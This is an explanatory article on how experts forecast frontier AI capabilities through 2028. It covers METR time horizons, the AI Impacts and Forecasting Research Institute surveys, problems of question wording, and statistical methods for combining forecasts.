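# Expert forecasts of frontier AI capability progress through 2028

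## What do these forecasts predict, and who makes them?

In expert forecasts of AI progress, researchers, practised forecasters and people inside the AI companies predict what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. Most of these forecasts concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, which in late 2026 means the top models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The predicted dates have moved much closer in recent years, from mid-century towards the near term. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find this shift in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND. Readers often mistake such forecasts for predictions of how far AI will change the economy or how much money AI companies will make.

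### Capability, economic effect and profit

A capability forecast predicts what the best AI systems will be able to do when given a task. It may concern a score on a standard test, the length of job a system can finish, a named milestone, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of work. Definitions of AGI vary. Sarma and colleagues define it as a system that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

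Forecasts of adoption and economic effect cover how many people and firms will use AI, and how this will affect output, jobs and wages. Adoption can differ widely even when capability is the same. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), more than half the population used AI in some countries in early 2026, while the share was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

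Forecasts of revenue and profit predict who will be paid and whether the payments will exceed the costs. Investors care most about durable returns, meaning profits that repay an investment and its cost of capital, and that competition does not soon erode.

A forecaster can expect AI models to become very capable but earn their developers little profit. Suppose an engineer predicts that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will complete a month-long software project for $300 in running costs, where a client now pays $15,000 in wages. She also expects five companies to sell such a model within a few months of one another. Competition would push the price down towards $300, and clients would keep nearly all of the saving. The sellers would earn a thin margin, out of which each would still have to cover the cost of its data centres and of training the model. Her forecast of economic effect would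 depend separately on how many clients change the way they work.

Even specialists can confuse forecasts of capability with forecasts of adoption. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median dates were 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. AI Impacts told respondents in both questions to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so both dates are capability forecasts. Sarma and colleagues, however, explain full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The 69-year gap is probably due more to the wording, since one question was about tasks and the other about occupations.

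### How to read a forecast

Most forecasters give a spread of possibilities and summarise it with a few points. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at the evaluation group METR, predicted the length of software task, measured in hours of a human engineer's work, that AI would be able to complete about half the time by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her median was 24 hours, meaning she thought the true figure was equally likely to be higher or lower. Her 20th percentile was around 15 hours and her 80th was around 40, so she gave a 60% chance to the range between them and a 20% chance to each side. The median is about 1.6 times the low figure, and the high figure is about 1.7 times the median. Similar ratios make sense for a quantity that grows by multiplication.

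Surveys take the median of the experts' own median forecasts. When a survey reports that "the median expert" expects something by 2030, each expert has named the year by which they think it is as likely as not to happen, and 2030 is the middle answer. That year doesn't show how unsure each expert is or how much the experts disagree.

A conditional forecast applies only if something else happens. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it is that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year they will agree if they do. The median answers were 80% and 2050. A single forecaster with exactly those views would put the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5), so quoting the result as "50% by 2050" leaves out the condition. Other conditions concern what people choose to do. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines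 Update*, give dates for automated AI research on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Forecasters like benchmarks because they leave little room for argument about whether a prediction came true. But Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best systems all score near the maximum and their scores no longer distinguish them. Test questions also leak into the data companies use to train their models, which inflates scores.

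### METR's time horizon

Many of the forecasts for 2028 use the time horizon, a measure from the nonprofit METR. It is the time a skilled person needs for a task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is easier to grasp than a benchmark score such as 70%, which means little to anyone who has not seen the questions.

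The procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out, begins with people. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can score. For most tasks the difficulty is the geometric mean of the successful times. The AI then attempts each task, typically six times. Next METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the chance of success, p, for a task of human length t. The curve runs on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so that each doubling of length counts as an equal step:

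p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log₂ t))

The fitted parameter a reflects the system's overall ability, and b reflects how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses one half, which is 2^(a/b). The 80% horizon is 2^((a − 1.39)/b), which is always shorter. If b is 0.6, the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, so a forecast that omits the success rate is hard to interpret.

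A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person; the AI usually finishes them much faster. The AI's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the job, such as a freelancer with no knowledge of the project, and METR warns that someone who already knows the code would often be quicker.

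The bigger reservation is that METR's main suite consists of tidy problems with clear success criteria, and most jobs are messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI on their own research work. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a composite index of test scores, so the ratios are rough, but even a large error would not close the gap. A forecast of METR's time horizon therefore applies to well-specified tasks, and extending it to ordinary work requires further argument.

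### The doubling formula

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, which makes them easy to project. If the horizon now is H₀ and it doubles every d months, the time until it reaches H₁ is

time to reach H₁ = d × log₂(H₁/H₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from the news outlet The Information that the best models in November 2026 could finish tasks of about a working week, which gives an H₀ of roughly 40 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times as long, so reaching it takes 5.6 doublings. At the 3.6-month doubling time in the same report, models would reach it about 20 months later, in the summer of 2028. The trend from 2019 to 2025 was slower, at about seven months per doubling, as METR (2026) reported when it enlarged its task suite in January. At that pace, models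 would reach tasks of a working year in early 2030.

So the doubling time, d, strongly affects forecasts for distant targets, and it is the more robust of the two inputs. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, varied the treatment of the human task times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the recent pace. It remains untested whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the doubling time.

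METR's measurements are less reliable for long tasks. Its January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured how long humans took on only five of them and estimated the rest. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out on 20 November and used a suite with much longer tasks.

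Equal multiples of a time horizon may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Beyond 30 minutes the steady relation roughly holds, so this is less of a concern for projections from today's horizons.

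The value of d may not stay constant. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow because data or energy runs short, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research.

### The forecasters

The largest surveys go to people who have published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts runs the best known one, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Its respondents know the technology firsthand, but few are professional forecasters.

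The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in numbered waves, so it can track how their forecasts change. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Superforecasters are practiced at estimating probabilities but usually have less technical knowledge of AI than the experts.

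Economists also answer separate surveys, which focus on growth, employment and productivity. They usually assume some level of AI capability and predict its effects on the economy.

Staff at AI companies see models before the public does and watch them work on real research. They also stand to gain or lose money and reputation depending on the outcome. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

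Independent modellers mostly build projections from trends and explicit assumptions instead of polling people. The most prominent is the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the group combined several trend lines with a simulation and concluded that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive during 2027. Outsiders can check each assumption in these projections, but one wrong assumption can make the whole forecast inaccurate.

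Members of the same group can still disagree widely. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### Why 2028

Several of these forecasts concern 2028. AI Impacts reported the odds its 2023 respondents gave to a list of milestones for that year, and the median superforecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2028. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is 15 months away. From a 40-hour start, the doubling formula gives a horizon by then of about 180 hours at the older pace, or roughly one month of human work, and about 720 hours at the recent pace, or more than four months. Measurements will soon show which pace is closer, whereas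 errors in a forecast for 2050 may not be found for decades.

### Frontier systems in December 2026

The best systems now finish well-specified software tasks that take a person about a week. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that in November Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He also reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. AI systems are weaker at tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

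## How are experts' forecasts collected?

Most of the evidence on what experts expect from AI comes from two projects. AI Impacts sends its survey, ESPAI, to thousands of researchers, who take about 15 minutes to complete it. The Forecasting Research Institute pays the few hundred experts on its panel, LEAP, to answer new questions roughly every month. Both projects use elicitation, which means turning a person's beliefs into a probability, a date or a quantity. This is difficult because a change in a question's wording can move the answer by decades.

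### ESPAI, a short survey of thousands

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They gathered the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and found email addresses for 20,066. They invited all 20,066, so AI Impacts chose the venues but not the individuals.

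The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so people with strong views on the dangers of AI, for example, would have little more reason to reply than anyone else. In a pilot, the researchers offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a much higher rate, so the researchers extended the offer to everybody. They also sent at least four reminders. About 1,600 addresses did not work. The researchers received 2,778 responses from the 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%.

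The whole questionnaire would take far too long for one person, so each respondent gets a random part of it. For instance, one set of questions covered 39 tasks, from folding laundry to replicating a machine-learning paper, and asked when AI would be able to do each. Each respondent was asked about four tasks, and each task drew around 250 estimates. Because questions are assigned at random, the people answering one question should resemble those answering another. Random assignment also makes it possible to test how a question's version affects the answers. If two random groups get different versions and their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the version.

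The survey's response rate was 15%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods says that response rates usually fall as mailing lists grow, and that about 10% is normal for a list of this size. A comparable survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a 4% response rate. A low rate biases the results only if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't, which is hard to check because the non-respondents' views are unknown.

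Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 people who had not responded to the invitation. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%. The low response from Asia probably makes the survey's forecast dates a little too late, because respondents who took their first degree there expected human-level machines 11 years sooner than the rest. The shortage of industry researchers is a bigger problem, because some of them see new models before anyone else.

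Other checks use respondents' behaviour within the survey. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end, and the average question was answered by 96% of the people who saw it, so not many people quit out of annoyance at the questions. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive. This makes it unlikely that enthusiasts dominated the sample, but it also means that most respondents were forecasting something they had not thought about very much. These checks don't rule out a difference of opinion between respondents and non-respondents that doesn't show in their public profiles. In the *FAQ*, Grace suggests paying some invitees much more than $50 to see whether the people this brings in give different answers.

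### LEAP, a standing panel

The institute selects its experts individually. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they wanted the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult. The panel had 339 experts at launch: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

The institute selected each group differently. The computer scientists were mostly either highly cited researchers, chosen across age groups to avoid having too many senior professors, or people who wrote the best-rated papers at top conferences. The institute chose economists based on citations, membership of an established panel of US economists, or attendance at conferences on the economics of AI. From industry, it sought named contributors to frontier models and technical staff at heavily funded AI companies. It drew policy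 specialists at random from the research staff of think tanks that work on AI. It also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of influential figures in AI. Invitees could recommend others, and to avoid getting only like-minded people, the institute asked each invitee for two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

Sixty superforecasters forecast alongside the experts. Most of them finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. About 1,400 members of the public also take part. Many of them worked hard on earlier studies by the institute, so they are probably more diligent than the average citizen.

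LEAP requires far more of participants than ESPAI does, and fewer people agree to take part. Across the four expert groups, 280 of the 4,013 people (7%) on the institute's full sampling lists completed at least one survey. In industry, the rate was 3.5%. Participants also differ from invitees in ways that could affect the results. About 28% have ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about advanced AI, compared with 14% of invitees. Only 8% work at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct both imbalances, and the headline results barely changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but giving more weight to the few lab employees on the panel can't show whether their colleagues who declined would have answered differently.

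Open Philanthropy funded LEAP and helped to fund the 2023 ESPAI. Its *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* announces a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to create LEAP, as part of the foundation's work on risks from advanced AI.

A typical LEAP survey has five or six questions. Each question comes with background, past figures where they exist, and the rules the institute will use to decide the answer. Panellists give a probability for an event. For a quantity, such as the best score on a mathematics benchmark at the end of 2030, they usually give three numbers, which they think the result has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

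Panellists also write down their reasons, and after three waves Murphy and colleagues had 1.7 million words of them, including more than 600,000 from experts and superforecasters. These reasons can show why forecasters disagree, which is not clear from the numbers alone. For example, two experts considered how far AI had come since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. One thought the record gave no grounds for expecting rapid progress by 2030, while the other found progress over the same years "qualitatively immense" and expected highly autonomous systems. They had the same information but judged it differently, so more data of the same kind would probably not have resolved their disagreement.

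Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, about $167 a survey. Superforecasters get half of that and members of the public $8 a survey. On top come prizes for the best written reasons and for accuracy. The accuracy prizes rest on proper scoring rules, which reward people for stating what they really believe. A simple one works like this. A forecaster gives an event the probability p. Her penalty is (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't. If she privately believes the chance is q, the penalty she should expect is

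q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the last term, so she does best by setting p equal to q. If she shades her forecast to sound bold or cautious, her expected score gets worse. ESPAI, by contrast, pays respondents the same $50 regardless of their answers.

However, a forecast cannot be scored until its outcome is known, so a forecast about 2040 cannot win a prize in 2027. The institute plans to identify the people who do well on near-term questions and then look at their long-run forecasts. It is not known whether skill at near-term forecasting carries over to long-run forecasting.

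LEAP's main advantage is that it surveys the same people repeatedly. If the panel's forecast shifts, most of the shift must come from people changing their minds, though some comes from people leaving. Expert completions fell 23% between the first and second waves, then 4%. The Forecasting Research Institute first repeated an old question in LEAP's eighth wave, published in June 2026. ESPAI also repeats its questions, but asks a new sample each time, so its researchers have to show that the samples are comparable. When they expanded from two venues to six in 2023, they checked authors from the original two separately and found similar opinions.

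### The Delphi method

Neither project has its experts meet as a group. Meetings let people share what they know, but the most senior or most stubborn person can determine the outcome. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and 1960s to let experts exchange views without that pressure. A facilitator sends the same question to each expert separately and collects anonymous answers with reasons. The facilitator then sends everyone a summary, usually the median, the range covered by the middle half of the group, and the arguments of anyone far outside that range. Experts can then revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers settle, often after two or three rounds.

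Suppose seven engineers estimate when AI will reliably run a month-long software project. Six say 2027 to 2029. The seventh says 2034, because she has tried to build tests for projects of that length and knows how little anyone can verify. In the second round, the others may move their estimates later after reading her reasons, or she may move hers earlier after reading theirs. The answers are anonymous, so people can change them without embarrassment.

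Agreement in the final round proves little, because some people move towards the median after hearing a good argument and others move just because it is the median. A facilitator can't tell which happened from the final numbers alone, so the written reasons and first-round answers are worth keeping.

LEAP slightly resembles a Delphi survey, because panellists can compare their forecasts with everyone else's once the institute publishes a wave, and some questions are repeated. But most of a year passed between the first wave and the first repeat, and the models improved a great deal in that time, so panellists who changed their forecasts may have been responding to their colleagues' views or to events. ESPAI gives respondents no feedback, which prevents herding but also stops them from learning from each other.

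### Asking for a year or for a probability

To find out when respondents expect something to happen, a researcher can fix a probability, such as 50%, and ask for the year, or fix a year and ask for the probability. ESPAI uses the first form for half of its respondents and the second for the other half, and each person answers in the same form throughout.

Experts gave later dates when asked for the chance of a milestone within a fixed number of years than when asked for the year it would reach a fixed probability. In 2023, the fixed-probability group gave human-level machines a 50% chance within 17 years, or by 2040, while the fixed-year group's answers implied 34 years, or 2057. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022. In principle, the form should make no difference, because a person with settled beliefs about how the chance rises over time would answer both questions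 consistently.

The well-known 2047 forecast combines answers from two groups that differed only in how the question was worded, yet disagreed by 17 years on average. The reason is a matter of speculation. People asked for the year when the chance reaches 50% may feel they should name one within a lifetime, while people asked for the chance within ten years can simply give a small number. If so, neither group had already thought about how the probability changes over time before being asked.

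Comparisons over time are more reliable than the individual dates, because the wording stays the same. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was sooner than the 37 years that both groups together gave in 2022.

### Every task and every occupation

A bigger change of wording accounts for the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey. One group of respondents gave 2047 for machines that can do every task, a milestone called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Another gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, which applies the same standard to every occupation. Both earlier surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years, including one of 104 years in 2022.

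These forecasts seem inconsistent. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do everything a surgeon or a shop assistant does, and full automation should arrive at about the same time as HLMI or earlier. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the difference, but the design of their survey makes it possible to test some possible explanations.

Differences between the people in the two groups are very unlikely to explain the pattern. Respondents were assigned at random, one question received 1,714 usable answers and the other 774, and the same pattern appeared three times in a row.

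Another possible explanation is that some respondents misread the question about jobs. Both questions told them to leave adoption aside, but some may have estimated when AI would be adopted across the economy, since it is hard to imagine a world without jobs without thinking about employers. Sarma and colleagues also read the question this way.

A third possible explanation for the gap is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents to the full automation question could allow for wars and collapses, but they would have had to consider such disruptions quite likely to account for the gap. For example, if the chance of full automation by 2116 were 90% without any disruption, lowering it to 50% would take a 44% chance of a disaster that stops AI progress for the rest of the period. The two forecasts also differ much earlier,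 with the chance reaching 10% in 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation.

The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for that, so they had just considered the hardest case they could imagine when they reached the main question. Respondents who were asked about HLMI had to consider "every task", but they weren't first prompted to think of the hardest one to automate.

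Other answers in the survey support this. Respondents expected the work of surgeons and AI researchers to become automatable after the HLMI date. They also expected machines to solve a famous open problem in mathematics after that date, even though HLMI means machines can do every task, including that one. The difference between "task" and "occupation" therefore doesn't fully explain the mismatch. Respondents may have overlooked some difficult tasks when forecasting HLMI and noticed them when asked about occupations.

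The 2023 data can't prove this explanation, because everyone who estimated a date for full automation was asked the preliminary questions first. Separating the effect of question order from that of wording would require a group who estimate the date without seeing those questions first. Another possible explanation is that many researchers think a job involves more than its tasks, such as responsibility or trust, despite the instruction to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself.

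Grace and colleagues also used a third, cruder method. They asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started in it, and extended that pace in a straight line. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years forecast for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This is a reason to give the HLMI date of 2047 more weight than the full automation date of 2116, but it is weak evidence, since human-level performance in most subfields would not necessarily produce a machine that can do everything.

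### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

LEAP's most quoted question also had a wording problem. In the first wave, panellists read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, beats any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, write literature reviews like a capable doctoral student, and book a family holiday, while household robots can load a dishwasher slowly and with occasional help.

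The original working paper reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. It cited the 23% as evidence that the panel expected much less progress than the heads of the AI companies did.

Within days, Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. She thought it described "either nearly AGI or AGI outright", which left panellists who expected AI to stall without an option that matched their view. She thought the label "slow" was worse, because it might have anchored everyone, including those with no fixed view, on a high idea of normal progress. She wanted the lowest option to be one in which AI more or less stagnates until 2031.

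A co-author of the paper replied in the comments, speaking for himself and not for the institute. He wrote that panellists had to say which scenario matched best, so anyone expecting less progress than the slow scenario could still choose it. He said the institute wanted a short question, and that other questions in the survey left room for very low expectations. He added that some people, contrary to Bouchard, thought the slow scenario had already happened. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued against Bouchard that panellists would probably have given the slow scenario more than 28% if they had found it wildly ambitious.

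Bouchard's answer to Tereick is hard to fault. Had the slow scenario received 95%, someone could have said that panellists had seen through the framing. If both a high and a low percentage can be taken to mean that the framing did no harm, then neither is evidence that it didn't. To measure the framing's effect, the institute would have to give a random half of the panel a different set of scenarios, as ESPAI does with its questions. The author said that LEAP was testing framing and would publish more on the tests.

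Her argument about the scenario itself was weaker. Frontier models now finish well-specified software tasks that take a person about a week, four years before the slow scenario's date, so that part of the scenario no longer looks ambitious. The robots support her side better. She noted that the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was mid-2032 for a capable household robot, although that question is about a reliable, general machine and the slow scenario's robot is neither.

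Her other, more technical objection led to a correction. The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. Bouchard compared this to forecasting an election, where a model that expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote does not give the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

The pseudonymous writer titotal took up this point and worked through it. In outline, let r be a panellist's probability that progress will really be rapid. Let a be the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share she expects to choose it if it isn't. The share she should expect overall is

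s = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Her answer is sure to equal r only if she expects the panel to be unanimous and right, so that a is 100% and b is zero. Otherwise the two match only by coincidence, and AI experts are seldom unanimous. Suppose she answers 23%. If she thinks 60% of the panel would choose "rapid" in a rapid world and nobody would otherwise, r is 38%. If she still expects 60% in a rapid world but thinks 20% would choose "rapid" in a world of slower progress, r is under 8%.

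The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. Suppose a panellist sees a 23% chance that 80% of the panel will choose "rapid", and a 77% chance that 5% will. She should state the average, about 22%, if the penalty is the square of the error, but the median, 5%, if the penalty is the size of the error. Few people will work this out during a 44-minute survey. One of the panel's own forecasters said in the discussion under Bouchard's post that he had misunderstood what the question was estimating.

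The institute asked the question this way because no one can look up whether progress was "rapid", so a plain probability could never be scored or rewarded. A forecast of the panel's vote can be checked against the actual vote. The author who replied to Bouchard cited research on this approach, which uses a group's later judgement in place of a fact. He defended calling the results probabilities, provided the words "best matching" went with them.

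The Forecasting Research Institute had nevertheless changed the text by 2 December 2025. The paper now reports that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panellists to say the rapid scenario fits best. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's post announcing the panel, has the same correction. The 28% for slow progress is also a predicted share of votes.

The new wording describes the question accurately, but it can't show what panellists meant by their answers. Some probably forecast the vote as asked, while others gave their own probability of rapid progress and treated the rest of the question as irrelevant. If everyone had done the second, the original interpretation of the 23% figure would have been right. The institute could settle this in a later wave by keeping the vote question and also asking panellists for their own probability of rapid progress, without scoring that answer.

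## How are many forecasts combined and weighted?

AI Impacts calculated 2047, its headline date for HLMI, in two steps. It turned each respondent's answers into a curve showing how the chance of HLMI rises over the years, then averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Other reasonable calculations give other dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the same survey, merged the answers about tasks with those about occupations, and arrived at 2073.

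### Fitting a curve to three answers

Each ESPAI respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Among respondents whom AI Impacts asked for years, the median answers for HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Three points don't show what probability a respondent would give for HLMI within 12 years, for example. Researchers need the values in between to combine answers given in years with answers given in probabilities.

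Grace and colleagues filled the gaps with a gamma distribution, a family of curves with a long right tail, used for quantities that can't be negative. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually misses a third. For each respondent, they chose the curve that minimized the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities.

Squared differences are a poor guide near 0% and 100%. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The difference is only ten percentage points, so the penalty was small, but the odds differ by a factor of 777. Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead:

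−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

Here p is the respondent's probability and q is the curve's. The penalty grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1, unless the respondent gave that same probability. He informally estimated that the original method fitted more than 15% of the responses extremely badly.

He also tried curves that pass through all three points. Neither change moved the combined forecast much, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. But the choice of curve matters a great deal when quoting a single respondent's forecast.

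### Five experts and several answers

The rule for combining forecasts matters more. Suppose five experts estimate the chance that by the end of 2028 AI will complete month-long software tasks with 80% success. Their answers are 90%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 5%.

The arithmetic mean of the five forecasts is 43%, and the median, the middle answer, is 40%. To find the geometric mean of odds, each probability p is first converted to odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 9, 1.5, 0.67, 0.25 and 0.053. The fifth root of their product is about 0.65, which converts back to a probability of 0.65/1.65, or 39.5%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, or log-odds, and converting back gives the same result.

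These three rules nearly agree here, but extreme forecasts affect them very differently. If the most sceptical expert lowers her answer from 5% to 0.1%, the mean barely moves and the median doesn't change, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 23%. Her new answer is a much stronger claim, because she now expects to be wrong once in 1,000 such cases rather than once in 20. The geometric mean of odds suits readers who think she has evidence for that claim, while the mean or the median suits those who think she is overconfident.

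A further adjustment, extremizing, pushes the combined log-odds away from zero, and so pushes the probability away from 50%. The analyst multiplies the average log-odds by a number a that is greater than one:

log-odds of the combined forecast = a × average log-odds of the experts

With a = 2, the 39.5% becomes 30%. This adjustment is used because experts may hold different evidence. Suppose three people start at even odds, each sees a separate piece of evidence, and each arrives at 70%. Someone who saw all three pieces would multiply the odds, 2.33 × 2.33 × 2.33, and arrive at 93%. If all three had read the same report, the right answer would still be 70%. AI forecasters follow many of the same benchmark results, so a large value of a would be hard to defend. Few long-range questions have resolved, so there is little data for estimating a better value.

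Finally, an analyst can give some experts more weight than others, as in performance weighting, which bases the weights on past accuracy. If the five experts' weights are 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, in the order of their answers above, the weighted mean is about 62%. If the sceptics have the better record and the weights are reversed, the mean is about 25%.

| Rule | Combined forecast | If the lowest answer falls from 5% to 0.1% |
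|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 43% | 42% |
| Median | 40% | 40% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 39.5% | 23% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized (a = 2) | 30% | 8% |
| Accuracy-weighted mean | 62% | 62% |

### How far the headline date moves

When each forecast is a curve showing probability by year, an analyst must also choose whether to combine the forecasters' probabilities for a given year or the years in which their curves reach a given probability.

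Taking the mean of the years works badly, because a date can be arbitrarily late but can't be earlier than today. In the 2023 ESPAI, among respondents who gave a year for a 50% chance of full automation of labour, the median was 70 years away and the mean was about 784,000 years away, because a few people entered enormous numbers. The problem was milder in an older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), where the median date for a 50% chance of human-level machines was 2040 and the mean was 2081.

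The geometric mean of odds fails on the ESPAI data because, in almost any given year, many respondents' curves are practically at 0% or 100%, and a single zero makes the combined forecast zero. Analysts can avoid this by winsorizing, or replacing the most extreme values with a chosen limit, but then the limit largely determines the result. Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean behaves roughly like a geometric mean of odds with every forecast below 10% raised to 10% and every forecast above 90% lowered to 90%. He considers that an extreme degree of distrust in respondents' extreme forecasts, since the survey itself asked them for the dates by which they would put the probability at 10% and 90%.

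That left him with the mean and the median of the probabilities. The median is convenient because it gives the same curve whether it is taken across the experts' probabilities for each year or across their years for each probability. If half of the experts put the chance above 50% by 2060, then half of them also reach 50% before 2060. He chose the median only for this convenience and rated his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low".

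To get his results, he used the median and the more flexible curves and merged the two questions. The figures below for the older method come from his rerun, so the date for occupations differs by a few years from the published 2116.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method, all tasks (HLMI) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Older method, all occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
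| Adamczewski, both questions merged | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50% date in the reanalysis is 26 years later than the familiar one for tasks and 37 years earlier than the one for occupations. Adamczewski gives years only for all the changes combined, but he rates the numerical effect of switching to the median as high and that of the new curves as minimal.

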